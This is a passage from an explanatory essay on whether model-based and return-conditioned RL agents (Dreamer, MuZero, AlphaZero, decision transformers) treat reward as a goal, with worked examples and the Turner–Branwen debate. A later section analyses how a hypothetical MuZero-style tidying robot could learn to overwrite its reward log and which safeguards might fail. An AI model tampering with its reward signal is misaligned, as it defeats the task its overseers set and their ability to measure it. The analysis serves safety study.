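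The Dreamer family of agents also learns to predict reward, but uses the predictions to train an actor. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the third version, DreamerV3. Its world model predicts the next hidden state, the reward and whether the episode continues. It also has to reconstruct the agent's input from the hidden state, which gives the hidden state a reason to keep details that have no bearing on reward. If the camera in the tidy room were in view, DreamerV3 would have a reason to represent it that MuZero lacks. (The reconstruction is optional. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) does without it and leaves the training of actor and critic unchanged.)

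DreamerV3 trains its actor on imagined experience. Starting from a remembered situation, the actor proposes actions and the world model predicts what follows, for 16 steps. The reward predictor supplies a reward for each step, and a critic estimates the return beyond the last one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the formula that combines them:

Rₜ = r̂ₜ + γ [ (1 − λ) V(sₜ₊₁) + λ Rₜ₊₁ ]

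Here r̂ₜ is the predicted reward, V is the critic's estimate, and λ sets how much the calculation relies on later imagined steps rather than on the critic's estimate for the next state.

Suppose the imagined rewards are 0 and then 1, and the critic gives values of 5 after the first step and 4 after the second. With a discount factor of 0.9 and λ at 0.5, the return from the second step is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. The return from the first is 0 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 4.6) = 4.32. If the critic had estimated 4 for the starting state, the first action did 0.32 better than expected, and the update makes that action more likely.

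This update is REINFORCE with an advantage in place of the return. The advantage, which multiplies the gradient, comes entirely from predictions. The actor learns only from imagined trajectories, so the reward signal can influence it only through networks that learned to predict that signal. The critic also learns from the rewards recorded in replayed experience.

Errors in those networks can therefore cause the actor to learn bad behavior. Hafner and colleagues found that at the start of training, when the weights were still random, the reward predictor and the critic could predict large rewards for no reason, which delayed learning. They fixed this by initializing the output weights of both to zero. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes the general risk, known as model exploitation, that errors build up over an imagined trajectory and bias the policy that learns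 from it.

DreamerV3 chooses actions by sampling from its actor, without search, so it no longer needs its reward predictor or critic after training. When MuZero plays Atari, it sums predicted rewards in its search tree, so deleting its reward predictor would change those sums and could change its next move.

### The newest systems

The latest main version is Dreamer 4, which Murphy also lists as the most recent. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) used 2,541 hours of recorded human play to train it to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft, without letting it practise in the game. A large transformer, the type of network that language models use, first learned to predict the video from the players' actions. The researchers then defined 20 tasks, such as obtaining a particular item, and used event labels in the recordings to assign a reward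 of 1 when a player accomplished a task and 0 otherwise. The reward predictor, a small network on top of the transformer, learned to estimate this reward for the current step and the next eight, given the task.

In the final stage of Dreamer 4's training, the transformer generated imagined play and the reward predictor labelled it with predicted rewards. The policy learned from these labels and from a value network's estimates, while the transformer stayed frozen. The policy chose actions using the same features as the reward predictor, and the transformer had learned those features partly by predicting reward.

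Several choices limit the damage that a wrong prediction can do. The update depends only on whether an imagined action did better or worse than expected, so a huge predicted reward counts for no more than a slight improvement. Another term keeps the policy close to the one that imitates the human players. Half of the training sequences showed a player succeeding at a task. To keep the world model from imagining success too often, the researchers left these sequences out when training it to predict the video. In 1,000 test games of an hour each, the agent made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent and found a diamond in 0.7 per cent.

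In robotics, *Dream to Remember* (2026) replaces the reward predictor with a classifier that predicts whether an imagined state completes the task, and uses its output as the reward at each imagined step. An imagined attempt ends as soon as the classifier is more than 90 per cent confident of success, partly so that the system can't keep collecting reward after it has finished. Without that rule, the system might earn the most imagined reward by reaching a state that the classifier counts as success and staying there.

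Dreamer agents can also plan at the moment of acting. *Dream-MPC* (2026) adds a planner to an earlier Dreamer agent. The planner simulates several candidate action sequences, scores them by predicted reward and value, and uses gradients to improve them before the agent acts. Predicted reward therefore helps select the action directly, as it does in MuZero.

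## Does searching for predicted reward make reward the agent's goal?

Turner doubts that tree search is enough to make reward an agent's goal, although his scope note leaves out agents like MuZero, whose search for moves with high predicted reward looks like acting for the sake of reward. He argued about this with Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes about AI, in a series of online comments. Their main example was AlphaZero.

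### Branwen's argument and Turner's reply

Branwen relies on the theorem that Monte Carlo tree search converges on the best move, given enough simulations. As the tree grows, more of its branches reach the end of the game, where the true reward replaces the network's estimate. In a complete tree, every branch ends this way, so errors in the network's estimates no longer affect the choice. Branwen concludes that the network is a cache, a store of approximate answers that saves the program from repeating its searches, which makes the calculation faster but doesn't change what is calculated.

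He also points to how programs with this kind of search play Go and chess. A program that is ahead will give up pieces or territory to make its win safer, and one that is behind will take big risks. The reward depends only on who wins, not on the margin. A program that valued captured pieces for their own sake would not play like this.

Turner agrees with Branwen that a program optimises reward if its search judges the end of each line by the reward it yields. (He first agreed to this for tree search in general and added the condition later.) He denies that AlphaZero optimises reward, because a learned evaluator judges most of the positions where its search stops. The whole system might therefore pursue something that accompanied reward in training, such as winning, capturing pieces or something stranger. Turner would call an agent reward-driven if it is effective mainly because of search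 at run time, and he excludes AlphaZero because it was still extremely good without search.

The preference for safe wins counts against the idea that these programs want to capture pieces, but it doesn't separate wanting reward from wanting to win, because only a win gives a reward of +1 in AlphaZero's tree. To tell the two goals apart, someone could freeze the network after training and reverse the simulator's rewards, so that a win gives −1 and a loss +1. One move from checkmate, the search would reach the actual end of the game, find −1 and avoid the mate. Twenty moves earlier, the search would rely mostly on the network's estimates, which still rate winning positions highly, so the program would keep playing to win. Branwen's description fits the program's behavior near checkmate, and Turner's fits its behavior earlier in the game.

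The cache comparison also assumes that something corrects the wrong entries. During training, finished games correct them, and Branwen relies on this when he argues that the system eventually fixes its errors. After training, a deep enough search can overrule a bad estimate for the current move, but the estimate stays in the network.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* names the two processes in this dispute. *Direct optimisation* searches for the action with the best outcome in the current situation. *Amortised optimisation* uses many past situations and their solutions to learn a function that maps a new situation straight to an answer. Learning the function takes much more computation than each later use. Policy networks are amortised, and Millidge puts Q-learning in the same group because its Q-values come from a learned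 function.

On this account, a direct optimiser targets reward, while an amortised agent repeats and generalises behaviour that led to reward in the past. With unlimited computation, the direct optimiser would find the best action, but the amortised agent would find only the best guess that its data support, which may be poor if the data contain no good solutions. Millidge argues that this matters for safety because a planner with enough computing power can act in ways that have nothing in common with its past behaviour, whereas an amortised agent tends to stay near its past behaviour and goes wrong mainly by generalising badly.

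AlphaZero and MuZero combine direct and amortised optimisation. They search using a learned prior to choose which moves to examine and a learned value estimate instead of playing out the rest of the game. Millidge still describes the core of such systems as direct optimisation, whereas Turner gives more weight to the learned parts, so the terms alone don't settle how to classify them. Both expect amortised optimisation to matter more in practice. Millidge thinks future systems will probably be hybrids in which it dominates, because planning in open-ended environments takes so much computation, though he is very unsure of this. Turner objected that direct optimisation had not worked at scale and asked why that would change.

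### What the convergence argument requires

The theorem is about unlimited search, and real searches are far more limited. Atari has 18 possible actions, so there are about 3.6 trillion ways to choose the next ten moves, but MuZero runs only 50 simulations.

The theorem also takes the model as given. AlphaZero's simulator follows the actual rules, so a complete search would find the move that leads to the most reward. Unlimited search in MuZero's learned model would find the actions with the highest predicted reward, which might be quite different from the reward the agent actually receives.

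*A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) gives an example in which a wrong model can fit the training data as well as the correct one. An agent chooses left or right several times in a row, and only the last choice affects the reward, which is 1 for left and 0 for right. The wrong model makes the same predictions as the correct one, except that it predicts a reward of 100 for going right every time, when the actual reward is 0. The training data come from random choices, so with 20 choices per attempt, about one attempt in a million goes right every time. Unless the data include such an attempt, both models predict every recorded reward correctly, and the multi-step reward loss that MuZero uses is the same for both.

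If the agent searched the wrong model exhaustively, it would find the predicted reward of 100, go right 20 times and receive nothing. With only 50 simulations, it would probably miss that sequence, finish with a left and receive 1. More search makes this agent better at maximising its predicted reward but worse at getting actual reward.

The example proves that a badly wrong model can fit the data, but it doesn't show that training would produce one. Jiang notes that with unlimited random data, the loss would identify the right model if the environment involves no chance. A loss that also checked predictions of the next state would need far less data, because the wrong model keeps track of earlier choices that make no difference in the real environment.

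In a random environment, the same loss can be lower for a wrong model than for the true one. In Jiang's second construction, the agent moves to state A or state C with equal probability. Left gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in C, and right gives the reverse, so an agent that observes its state can always get 1. Training replays the recorded actions in the model and compares the predicted rewards with the recorded ones. The true model samples A or C independently, so its state differs from the recorded one half the time. If the recorded actions were random, its average squared error is 0.5. A false model that always leads to a state B, where either action gives 0.5, has an average squared error of 0.25. Even infinite data would not change this. A planner using the false model would value the best policy at 0.5 instead of 1, so it would choose a guaranteed 0.7 over that policy and lose 0.3 on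 average.

Branwen also appeals to convergence in training. When an agent acts on a wrong prediction, training on the recorded reward corrects the prediction. He imagines a version of Othello with a button that wins the game on the first move. The optimal agent presses it and learns nothing else about Othello. Turner questions whether results about full convergence apply to systems that developers stop training early, and Branwen agrees that most agents will not converge fully outside simple problems.

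Experience also corrects overestimates of reward more reliably than underestimates. The agent tends to try an action when its model predicts too much reward for it, and then discovers the error. If the model predicts too little, the agent has no reason to try the action, so the error can last indefinitely. An agent could therefore settle into a routine and never find the winning button.

### How much of the agent's strength comes from search?

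Schrittwieser and colleagues ran several experiments that bear on Turner's test. In Go, they trained MuZero with searches of about 0.1 seconds per move. After training, it kept getting stronger with searches of up to 10 seconds, and it kept pace with AlphaZero, which searched with a perfect simulator. Turner may be right that the raw policy network plays well, but they found that search made play in Go much stronger throughout training, which agreed with earlier results for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor.

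The results in Atari are closer to Turner's description. Averaged over 57 games, scores rose only slightly with more search and levelled off at about 100 simulations. MuZero still played well with a single simulation, which meant following its policy network alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the network had absorbed the benefits of search by the end of training. But in Ms. Pacman, MuZero played noticeably better with search than with the raw network throughout training.

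Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained smaller MuZero agents on five games and also varied the amount of search after training. They found that very large searches could make the agents play worse.

| Game | Effect of more search after training | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Go, full board | Large gains, up to about 100 times the search time used in training | Schrittwieser and colleagues |
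| Go on a 9×9 board, and Gomoku (five in a row) | Gains continued with larger searches | Guei and colleagues |
| 57 Atari games, on average | Slight gains up to about 100 simulations, then level or slightly lower | Schrittwieser and colleagues |
| Pong | No change from an already near-perfect score | Guei and colleagues |
| Breakout and Ms. Pacman | Lower scores after thousands of simulations | Guei and colleagues |

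If Turner's test is decisive, the same algorithm could count as reward-driven in Go but not in most Atari games. The share of performance that comes from search is also hard to define. Suppose an agent scores 80 with its policy network alone, 0 with search alone and 100 with both. Search contributes 20 points if it is added after the policy network and none if it is added first.

A small contribution from search can also be misleading. An agent might follow its policy network on 99 moves out of 100 and let search overrule the network only when getting reward and doing the task call for different moves. Its scores would show little benefit from search, even though search had made the choice that Turner's definition is about. Good play without a search tree also doesn't prove that the agent isn't searching, because a network might learn to search within its own layers. Millidge raises this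 possibility but thinks current designs make it difficult, since information passes through a fixed number of steps with no loops.

### Search as a teacher

Search affects MuZero's play even when the agent doesn't search, because the policy network learned by copying earlier searches. Schrittwieser and colleagues tested this part of the design by replacing MuZero's training with Q-learning and removing search. On Ms. Pacman, the altered agent only equalled R2D2, the leading model-free agent, and scored far below MuZero. In the main tests, R2D2 averaged about 42,000 points at this game and MuZero about 243,000. The team also trained agents with different amounts of search and tested them all with 50 simulations. An agent trained with six simulations per move, fewer than the game's eight actions, still learned to play effectively, but agents trained with more did much better.

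Hamrick and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion about MuZero in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*. Planning helped mainly during learning, by producing more informative experience and better targets for the policy network. At test time, search improved little on the policy network alone in most domains, even with a large search budget. Planning only two steps ahead worked surprisingly well, even in Go. Planning alone was not enough for strong performance in unfamiliar situations.

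The experiments by He and colleagues seem to contradict this. They trained 30 MuZero agents to balance a pole on a moving cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and 20 to play Breakout. In all three tasks, the agents did substantially better when they searched than when they used their policy priors alone, at every stage of training.

The timing of the tests reconciles the two results. He and colleagues tested their agents throughout training, when the prior still had much to learn from search. They suggest that the policy networks in Hamrick and colleagues' study may already have converged on the best policy, which would leave search nothing to improve. Part of the gap may also come from the baseline, which sampled actions from the prior and so sometimes took actions that the prior rated as poor.

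The gain from search might also come from the value network rather than predicted reward, because MuZero's search uses both. To isolate the learned model, He et al. removed the value network from the search and scored each state by taking random actions inside the model and adding up the predicted rewards. Given enough simulations, this search still beat the prior in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than the same search with the true simulator. In Breakout it never beat the prior.

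This version resembles the direct search on reward that Turner accepts as optimising reward, except that it uses predicted rewards. It worked only with help from the amortised part of the agent. When He and colleagues gave every action the same prior, so that the prior no longer guided the search, it showed some competence in Cart Pole but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. The same search did far better with the true simulator.

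The search in these agents could not do its work without the policy network. The network is therefore more than a cache, which saves a search from repeating work it could have done alone.

### Where the model is accurate

To find out why free search failed, He and colleagues compared the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total the real environment would give. For the agent's usual behaviour, the error was close to zero over the first few steps and grew as the model predicted further ahead. They measured this up to ten steps ahead in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. They then checked every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two tasks. The error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose, and this pattern seemed to become clearer with more training.

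Models from early in training also made large errors when He and colleagues used them to evaluate the better policies that the same agents learned later, at least in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. Deeper search doesn't help in that case, because it selects plans by their predicted reward, and the model may not predict a high reward for a good plan.

Guei and colleagues looked at what the model represents by training a decoder, a network that turns MuZero's hidden state back into a picture of the game. The decoder had little overall effect on how well the agents played. In Go and Gomoku, the pictures stayed clear for a few imagined moves and were blurred after 20. In the Atari games, small moving objects such as the ball in Breakout went wrong sooner. The score display also tended to blur, although the agents had learned to predict the points. (Some of the blur may come from the decoder, which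 had trouble with Atari even when MuZero had just seen the real screen.)

They also decoded a search tree from Gomoku and found impossible positions in it, including stones on occupied points and moves after the game was over. The decoded images were blurred, but the value estimates remained accurate for about ten moves past the end of a game. In one line of play, White completed five in a row after Black had already won, and the estimate continued to favour Black. The estimates stayed accurate because MuZero's training teaches the network to keep predicting the same result after a game ends.

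Guei and colleagues explain that MuZero can play so well with such a model because its search averages many estimates. In Go, some were too high and others too low, so their average was closer to the truth than a single estimate from deep in the tree. They argue that the search still converges on the best move if the errors average out to zero. This condition fails in Jiang's example, where the model predicts a reward of 100 for an unbroken run of rights. The search stores the predicted reward for each step it examines, so returning to that sequence would give the same 100.

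### An untried way to raise the reward

Suppose a robot with MuZero's design tidies rooms, and one of its possible actions would overwrite the reward log. If the robot has never taken that action, its reward predictor hasn't been trained on the result and has to extrapolate. The prediction could be too high or too low. We can't tell which, because He and colleagues measured the size of the errors on unusual actions but not their direction.

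The search is also unlikely to compute a reward prediction for the tampering action. Schrittwieser and colleagues report that MuZero's network quickly learns not to propose actions that never occur in its training games, so the search doesn't need a list of legal moves beyond the first step. In the same way, the network would learn to give the untried tampering action a prior close to zero. The search would then pass it over, like action C in the small tree, however much reward it would bring.

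If the search did range more widely, the agent would probably choose a useless plan whose return the model overestimates before it found a way of tampering that works. Suppose 1,000 untried plans are all worth nothing, and the model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Then there is about a 74 per cent chance that at least one plan has a predicted return above 3. Since all the plans are worth nothing, a search that picks the highest prediction will pick the one the model overestimates most.

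This protection depends on the agent's inexperience, so it would fail if the robot tampered once by accident. Even then, MuZero would respond differently from REINFORCE, in which the recorded reward directly makes the action more likely. MuZero first trains its reward predictor on the record, so that it predicts a reward of, say, 50 for overwriting the log. The action's prior rises only after a later search visits the action, finds the high prediction and spends most of its simulations there. Random noise in the search can cause that visit. MuZero Reanalyze could also find the high prediction when it repeats an old search, without the robot acting again.

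The predictor can learn that tampering leads to high reward without the agent ever tampering by accident, if the training data include recordings of other agents or people who tampered and received a high reward. A prior that imitates their behaviour would then propose tampering as well.

Tampering might also require no unusual action. The prior rates one step at a time, so each step on a route to the reward log, such as crossing a room, opening a door or pressing a key, could have a high prior even if the robot has never taken those steps in that order. The search would still have to look far enough ahead to reach the log, unless the value network already gave a high estimate to positions along the way.

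The protection would also weaken in a model that generalises better. He and colleagues tested small agents that learned only from their own play, so the agents' models had little basis for predicting anything else. A model that had learned from other data how computers store rewards might correctly predict the effect of overwriting the log before the agent had ever tried it. The prior would then be the remaining obstacle, and developers could accidentally remove that obstacle, for example by flattening the prior to encourage exploration or by allowing far more simulations per move.

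## What does a policy do when it is told which return to reach?

A return-conditioned policy receives a *target return* as an input, along with its observations, and produces the kind of action that went with that return in its training data. It does this without searching or predicting reward. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the idea in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (2019). His design swaps the roles of action and return in Q-learning, where the network takes an action as input and outputs a predicted return.

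### Relabelling the past

Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, turned the proposal into a working algorithm. Their agents follow commands such as "achieve a return of 50 in the next 200 steps". To get training data, the program takes a stretch of recorded play and treats its total reward and length as if they had been the command. An attempt that earned 12 in 80 steps is a correct example of how to earn 12 in 80 steps, even if the command at the time was to earn 50. The network then learns, by supervised learning, to predict the recorded action from the state and the relabelled command.

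In a very small environment, the action probabilities can also be computed by counting. Among the recorded stretches that start in the current state and have the requested return and length, the probability of an action is the fraction that begin with it. In one example from Srivastava and colleagues, action A gives a reward of 2 and leads to a state where the only move gives −1, while action B gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. A command for a return of 1 selects B if the requested length is one step and A if it is two steps, because A's rewards add up to 2 − 1 = 1.

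In REINFORCE, an episode with a return of 0 doesn't change the policy. When the policy is told which return to reach, the return is only a label, so the network trains on that episode as much as on any other and learns from it how to get 0.

The learning rule therefore does not favour high returns. To get high scores, Srivastava and colleagues designed the program around the network to store only the best episodes so far. The program draws each new target from a range that runs from the average return of the top episodes to one standard deviation above it. If the agent then does better than before, through luck or generalisation, the new episode enters the store and raises later targets. Agents trained this way clearly outscored an actor-critic method and a form of Q-learning on a task based on the video game Doom, but they learned to balance a double pendulum much more slowly than the usual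 methods did.

### The decision transformer

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied a similar idea to a transformer that learns from a fixed set of recordings. The network reads an episode as a sequence:

Ĝ₁, s₁, a₁, Ĝ₂, s₂, a₂, …

Here s is a state, a is an action, and Ĝₜ is the *return-to-go*, the undiscounted sum of the rewards from step t to the end of the episode. An episode with rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 2 has returns-to-go of 3, 3, 2 and 2. The network predicts each action from what comes before it in the sequence, up to a limit of 30 or 50 steps in Atari games. For games with a fixed set of actions, the loss is

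L = −Σ log π(aₜ | Ĝ₁, s₁, a₁, …, Ĝₜ, sₜ)

averaged over the steps. It is small when the network gives the recorded action a high probability: a probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, and a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69. For continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, the loss is the squared difference between the predicted action and the recorded one. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the same squared loss for upside-down reinforcement learning in general.

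After training, the user supplies the first return-to-go. The network picks an action, the environment returns a reward, and the program subtracts that reward from the target before the next step. If the user asks for 3 and the first two rewards are 0 and 1, the target for the third step is 2. (The shrinking target also shows the policy which rewards have arrived.)

Chen and colleagues trained the network on 1 per cent of the experience that a Q-learning agent had collected in each of four Atari games. On three of the games, it was competitive with conservative Q-learning, a version of Q-learning designed to learn from fixed recordings. On the fourth, Qbert, it scored 15 and conservative Q-learning scored 104, on a scale where a professional player scores 100.

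They also tested whether the network was just imitating the best recordings. On robot-control tasks with plenty of data, a policy trained to imitate the top tenth of the recordings did about as well as the decision transformer. On Atari, where data were scarce, the imitation policy did much worse. In Breakout it scored 29, against 268 for the decision transformer and 139 for a policy trained to imitate all the recordings. The poor episodes apparently helped the network play well, as long as they were labelled with their low returns.

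### Matching a return and maximising it

Suppose a safe action always pays 5, while a gamble pays 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing. The recorded behaviour chose each of them half the time, for an average return of 4. With unlimited data, a return-conditioned policy chooses an action with probability

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

where β is the recorded behaviour and g is the target return. This formula comes from Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* The policy starts from past behaviour and gives more weight to actions that more often preceded the requested return.

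Only the gamble ever paid 10. A request for 10 therefore gives the gamble a probability of 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.15 = 1, and the policy earns 3 on average. The possible requests compare as follows:

| Target return | Action chosen | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gamble | 3 |
| 5 | Safe action | 5 |
| 10 | Gamble | 3 |

The policy takes the gamble both when the user asks for the worst outcome and when the user asks for the best. An agent that maximised expected return would take the safe action whatever return the user requested. To get the best average return from this policy, the user has to know to ask for 5. A request for 3, the gamble's true average, matches no recorded episode, so the data don't determine what the policy does.

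### When a high target gives the best policy

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the policy gets close to its target under three conditions:

1. The recordings contain the requested return. Write α for the smallest share of episodes, from any starting state, that achieved it.
2. The environment is nearly deterministic. At each step, the chance of an unexpected reward or next state is at most ε.
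3. The target falls by exactly the reward received at each step.

For episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the average return then falls short of the target by no more than

ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

If ε is 0, the shortfall is 0, and a request for the highest achievable return produces the best policy. A little randomness can weaken this guarantee a lot. Suppose ε is 0.001 and episodes last ten steps, so the largest possible shortfall is 10. If a tenth of the episodes achieved the target, the bound on the shortfall is 1.2. If only one in a hundred did, the bound is 10.2, which is too large to rule out any policy.

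The first condition can be hard to meet even without randomness. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe an environment with a good route and a worse one that can earn at most half as much. The recorded behaviour exploited the worse route more reliably, so asking for any total that both routes can reach leads the policy to the worse one. Only asking for more than the worse route can earn leads it to the good one, and the number of recordings needed to see such a total grows as 10 to the power H/2, where H is the number of steps. For 20 steps, that is ten billion recordings. Q-learning avoids the problem because it needs only recordings of the individual steps, from which it can work out the value of a whole route.

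Q-learning can also combine parts of different episodes. Suppose some recorded episodes start in room A. Some of these go to the hall, turn left and earn 0, and the rest go to the kitchen and earn 5. Other episodes start in room B, go to the hall, turn right and earn 10. The best plan from room A is to go to the hall and turn right, and Q-learning finds it because it learns that the hall is worth 10. No recorded episode from room A earns more than 5, and a return-conditioned policy told to earn 5 goes to the kitchen. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that such policies can't, in general, combine episodes this way, even with unlimited data.

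### Luck

In the gamble example, a user who knows to ask for 5 gets the best policy. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a case where no requested return produces the best policy. One action always gives a reward of 1, and the other two are gambles. One gamble averages −2.5 but sometimes gives exactly 1. In a third of the recorded episodes with a return of 1, the action was that gamble, so a policy asked for 1 takes it a third of the time and averages −0.17.

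The episodes that earned a return of 1 include the gambles that succeeded but not the ones that failed. A policy trained only on these episodes would treat the gamble as if it always succeeded. More data or a larger network doesn't help, because the proportions in these episodes stay the same.

In experiments by Paster and colleagues, an ordinary return-conditioned policy averaged at best −0.02 on this task, while conservative Q-learning and their own method, ESPER, both reached the maximum of 1. ESPER groups episodes so that knowing an episode's group doesn't help predict the outcomes of the environment's chance events. It then relabels each episode with the average return of its group. In the example with the safe 5, the groups would be the two actions, labelled 5 and 3. A request for 5 would select the safe action, a request for 3 would select the gamble, and no episode would be labelled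 10. ESPER also did best in Connect Four against a randomised opponent and in the puzzle game 2048.

By relabelling with averages, ESPER changes the target from an outcome to the expected return of a way of behaving, which is closer to what a critic estimates.

Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, note that Schmidhuber had already acknowledged the difficulty in his report and suggested using expected returns in random environments. They studied an agent that repeats the cycle of acting, relabelling and retraining in a finite environment, leaving aside errors from limited data and imperfect networks. In a deterministic environment, the cycle converges on optimal behaviour. They prove that the result stays close to optimal in a slightly random environment for two special cases and for a variant that always mixes in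 some random actions. In some environments that are already random, however, a tiny change in the environment's probabilities can make the agent's rate of success change abruptly.

When a policy is told to reach a rare return, a tiny change in probabilities can completely change its choice. Suppose gamble X pays 10 once in a million attempts and gamble Y never does. A policy told to reach 10 always picks X. If Y instead pays 10 once in a million attempts and X never does, the policy told to reach 10 always picks Y, although each probability has changed by only one millionth.

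### Conditioning on success

Some methods condition on success instead of an exact return. The gamble example fits this setup if each episode counts as a success with probability return/10. The safe action then succeeds half the time and the gamble 30 per cent of the time. The safe action accounts for 0.25 / 0.40 = 62.5 per cent of all successes. A policy that imitates the successful episodes takes the safe action with that same probability and earns 4.25 on average, compared with 4 before.

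Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that exact conditioning on success never makes the success rate worse. He also gives the size of the gain. At each state, the following three quantities are equal:

- the relative improvement from choosing the next action with the new policy and then continuing with the old one;
- the distance between the new and old policies, measured by the χ² divergence, which heavily penalises giving a high probability to actions that used to be rare;
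- the *action-influence*, which is the squared ratio of the standard deviation of the actions' success rates to their mean.

In the example, the success rates of 0.5 and 0.3 have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The action-influence is (0.1/0.4)² = 0.0625, which matches the 6.25 per cent increase from 4 to 4.25. The method changes little when actions differ little. In Russo's example, two actions succeed 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time, and conditioning closes only 1 per cent of the gap to the best policy.

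Russo also shows that conditioning on success solves an optimisation problem. To a first approximation, it gives the largest improvement possible within a certain distance of the old policy, and the data determine that distance. It is therefore in the same family as PPO, and matching and maximising differ less than the gamble suggests. They differ even less when the procedure is repeated. If each new policy collects the data for the next round, the share of safe actions in the example rises from 62.5 per cent to 73.5 after two rounds and 93 after five, and the average return approaches 5.

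The definition of success strongly affects what the policy does. Developers often count an episode as a success if its return exceeds a threshold. Russo says this can enlarge the improvement but can also move the policy away from the true objective. The gamble shows both effects. If success means a return of at least 5, the policy takes the safe action 77 per cent of the time and earns 4.54. If it means at least 10, the policy always gambles and its average return falls from 4 to 3, although its rate of "success" doubles. Commands can also express thresholds. *Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2022) trained agents on commands that state how the return should relate to a given number, in a simple choice task and a pole-balancing task.

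### How closely does the return follow the target?

Early results suggested that trained policies follow their targets well. Srivastava and colleagues gave a trained agent a range of targets in a spacecraft-landing game and found a correlation of about 0.98 between the returns they asked for and the average returns they got. The agent produced low returns on request, although most of its later training used episodes with nearly the maximum return. Some other agents did not produce very low returns when asked to.

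Chen and colleagues reported a high correlation between target and achieved returns on every task they tried. The two matched almost perfectly in Pong and in two simulated walking tasks, HalfCheetah and Walker. In the Atari game Seaquest, some targets above the best return in the recorded episodes produced returns that also exceeded it, so the network can sometimes extrapolate.

Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, later found much weaker control. They gave several versions of the decision transformer targets spaced 100 apart and averaged 30 attempts at each. The results were consistently far from the targets. In HalfCheetah, where Chen and colleagues had seen an almost perfect match, changing the target had almost no effect on the result.

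Differences in the recordings may explain part of the conflict. Chen and colleagues made their comparison with data from an agent's whole training history, which ranged from beginner's play to moderate skill. If all the recorded episodes earn similar returns, the target does little to help the network predict actions. The target can also be redundant when the network has the recent history, because, as Chen and colleagues suggest, a transformer may use past actions to work out which policy produced an episode. If the last 20 steps already show clumsy play, a target that marks the episode as poor adds less information.

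Training doesn't ensure that the policy uses the target return, because the loss only measures how well the policy predicts the recorded actions. Srivastava and colleagues first placed the command, which contains the target, next to the state in the input. Results varied widely, so they switched to designs in which the command multiplies some of the network's internal signals, which makes it hard to ignore.

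Yang and Zhang add a learned Q-function to fix this. During training, they raise or lower the target slightly and penalise the policy if the estimated value of its action moves in the opposite direction. They report that results match targets much more closely. They also prove that, if the recordings cover all possible actions, the policy's choice approaches the action with the highest Q-value as the target grows without limit. The fix therefore makes the policy easier to control at ordinary targets, but makes it maximise predicted return at very large ones, which are standard in tests of these policies.

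### Is the target a goal?

The target return works partly like a goal. In policies that respond to it, changing the target alone changes behaviour. Each reward received is subtracted from the target, which lets the policy adjust along the way. If an expected reward doesn't arrive, the remaining target stays high, and the policy switches to actions that were associated in training with a high return from that point.

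But a policy with the target as its goal would choose the action most likely to reach it, and return-conditioned policies don't always do this. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, one action gives a return of 1 with high probability and another does so with low probability, but the recorded behaviour mostly chose the worse action. Suppose the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and the better action makes up only 10 per cent of the recordings. Both actions then produce a return of 1 equally often in the recordings (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1), so a policy asked for a return of 1 chooses each action half the time. It succeeds 50 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent in the recordings, but an agent trying to get 1 would always take the better action and succeed 90 per cent of the time.

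The policy also has no preference among targets. Training doesn't favour an episode labelled 50 over one labelled 10, so nothing in the loss would lead the policy to want a larger number in its input. If "wanting reward" means preferring more of it, the preference belongs to the user who sets the target, or to a surrounding program like the one Srivastava and colleagues wrote.

Ringer, who argued that models don't get reward, made an exception for decision transformers because reward is explicitly an input. But he still groups them with generative models, which produce likely continuations of their data, rather than with systems that want reward. The example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 supports him, since the policy reproduces the proportions in its data even when they work against the target. Chen and colleagues point out that improving a policy by optimising a learned value function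 can exploit the function's errors, and that their method has no such step. The false prediction in Jiang's example could mislead a planner, but a decision transformer has no such prediction to search for.

However, the label "generative model" describes how the network learned, not what it learned to generate. If the recorded players planned carefully to get reward, a network that imitates them accurately will reproduce their choices, including any in which they gave up the task for reward. The network may also learn to represent which events lead to reward. Chen and colleagues trained a modified decision transformer to predict return as well as actions in a game where the agent must pick up a key in one room to earn a reward at a door two rooms later. Its return prediction changed as the episode unfolded, and its attention concentrated on the moments when the agent picked up the key or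 reached the door. The standard version isn't trained to predict return, so this result shows what the architecture can learn, not what an ordinary decision transformer uses when it acts.

### Quality labels for language models

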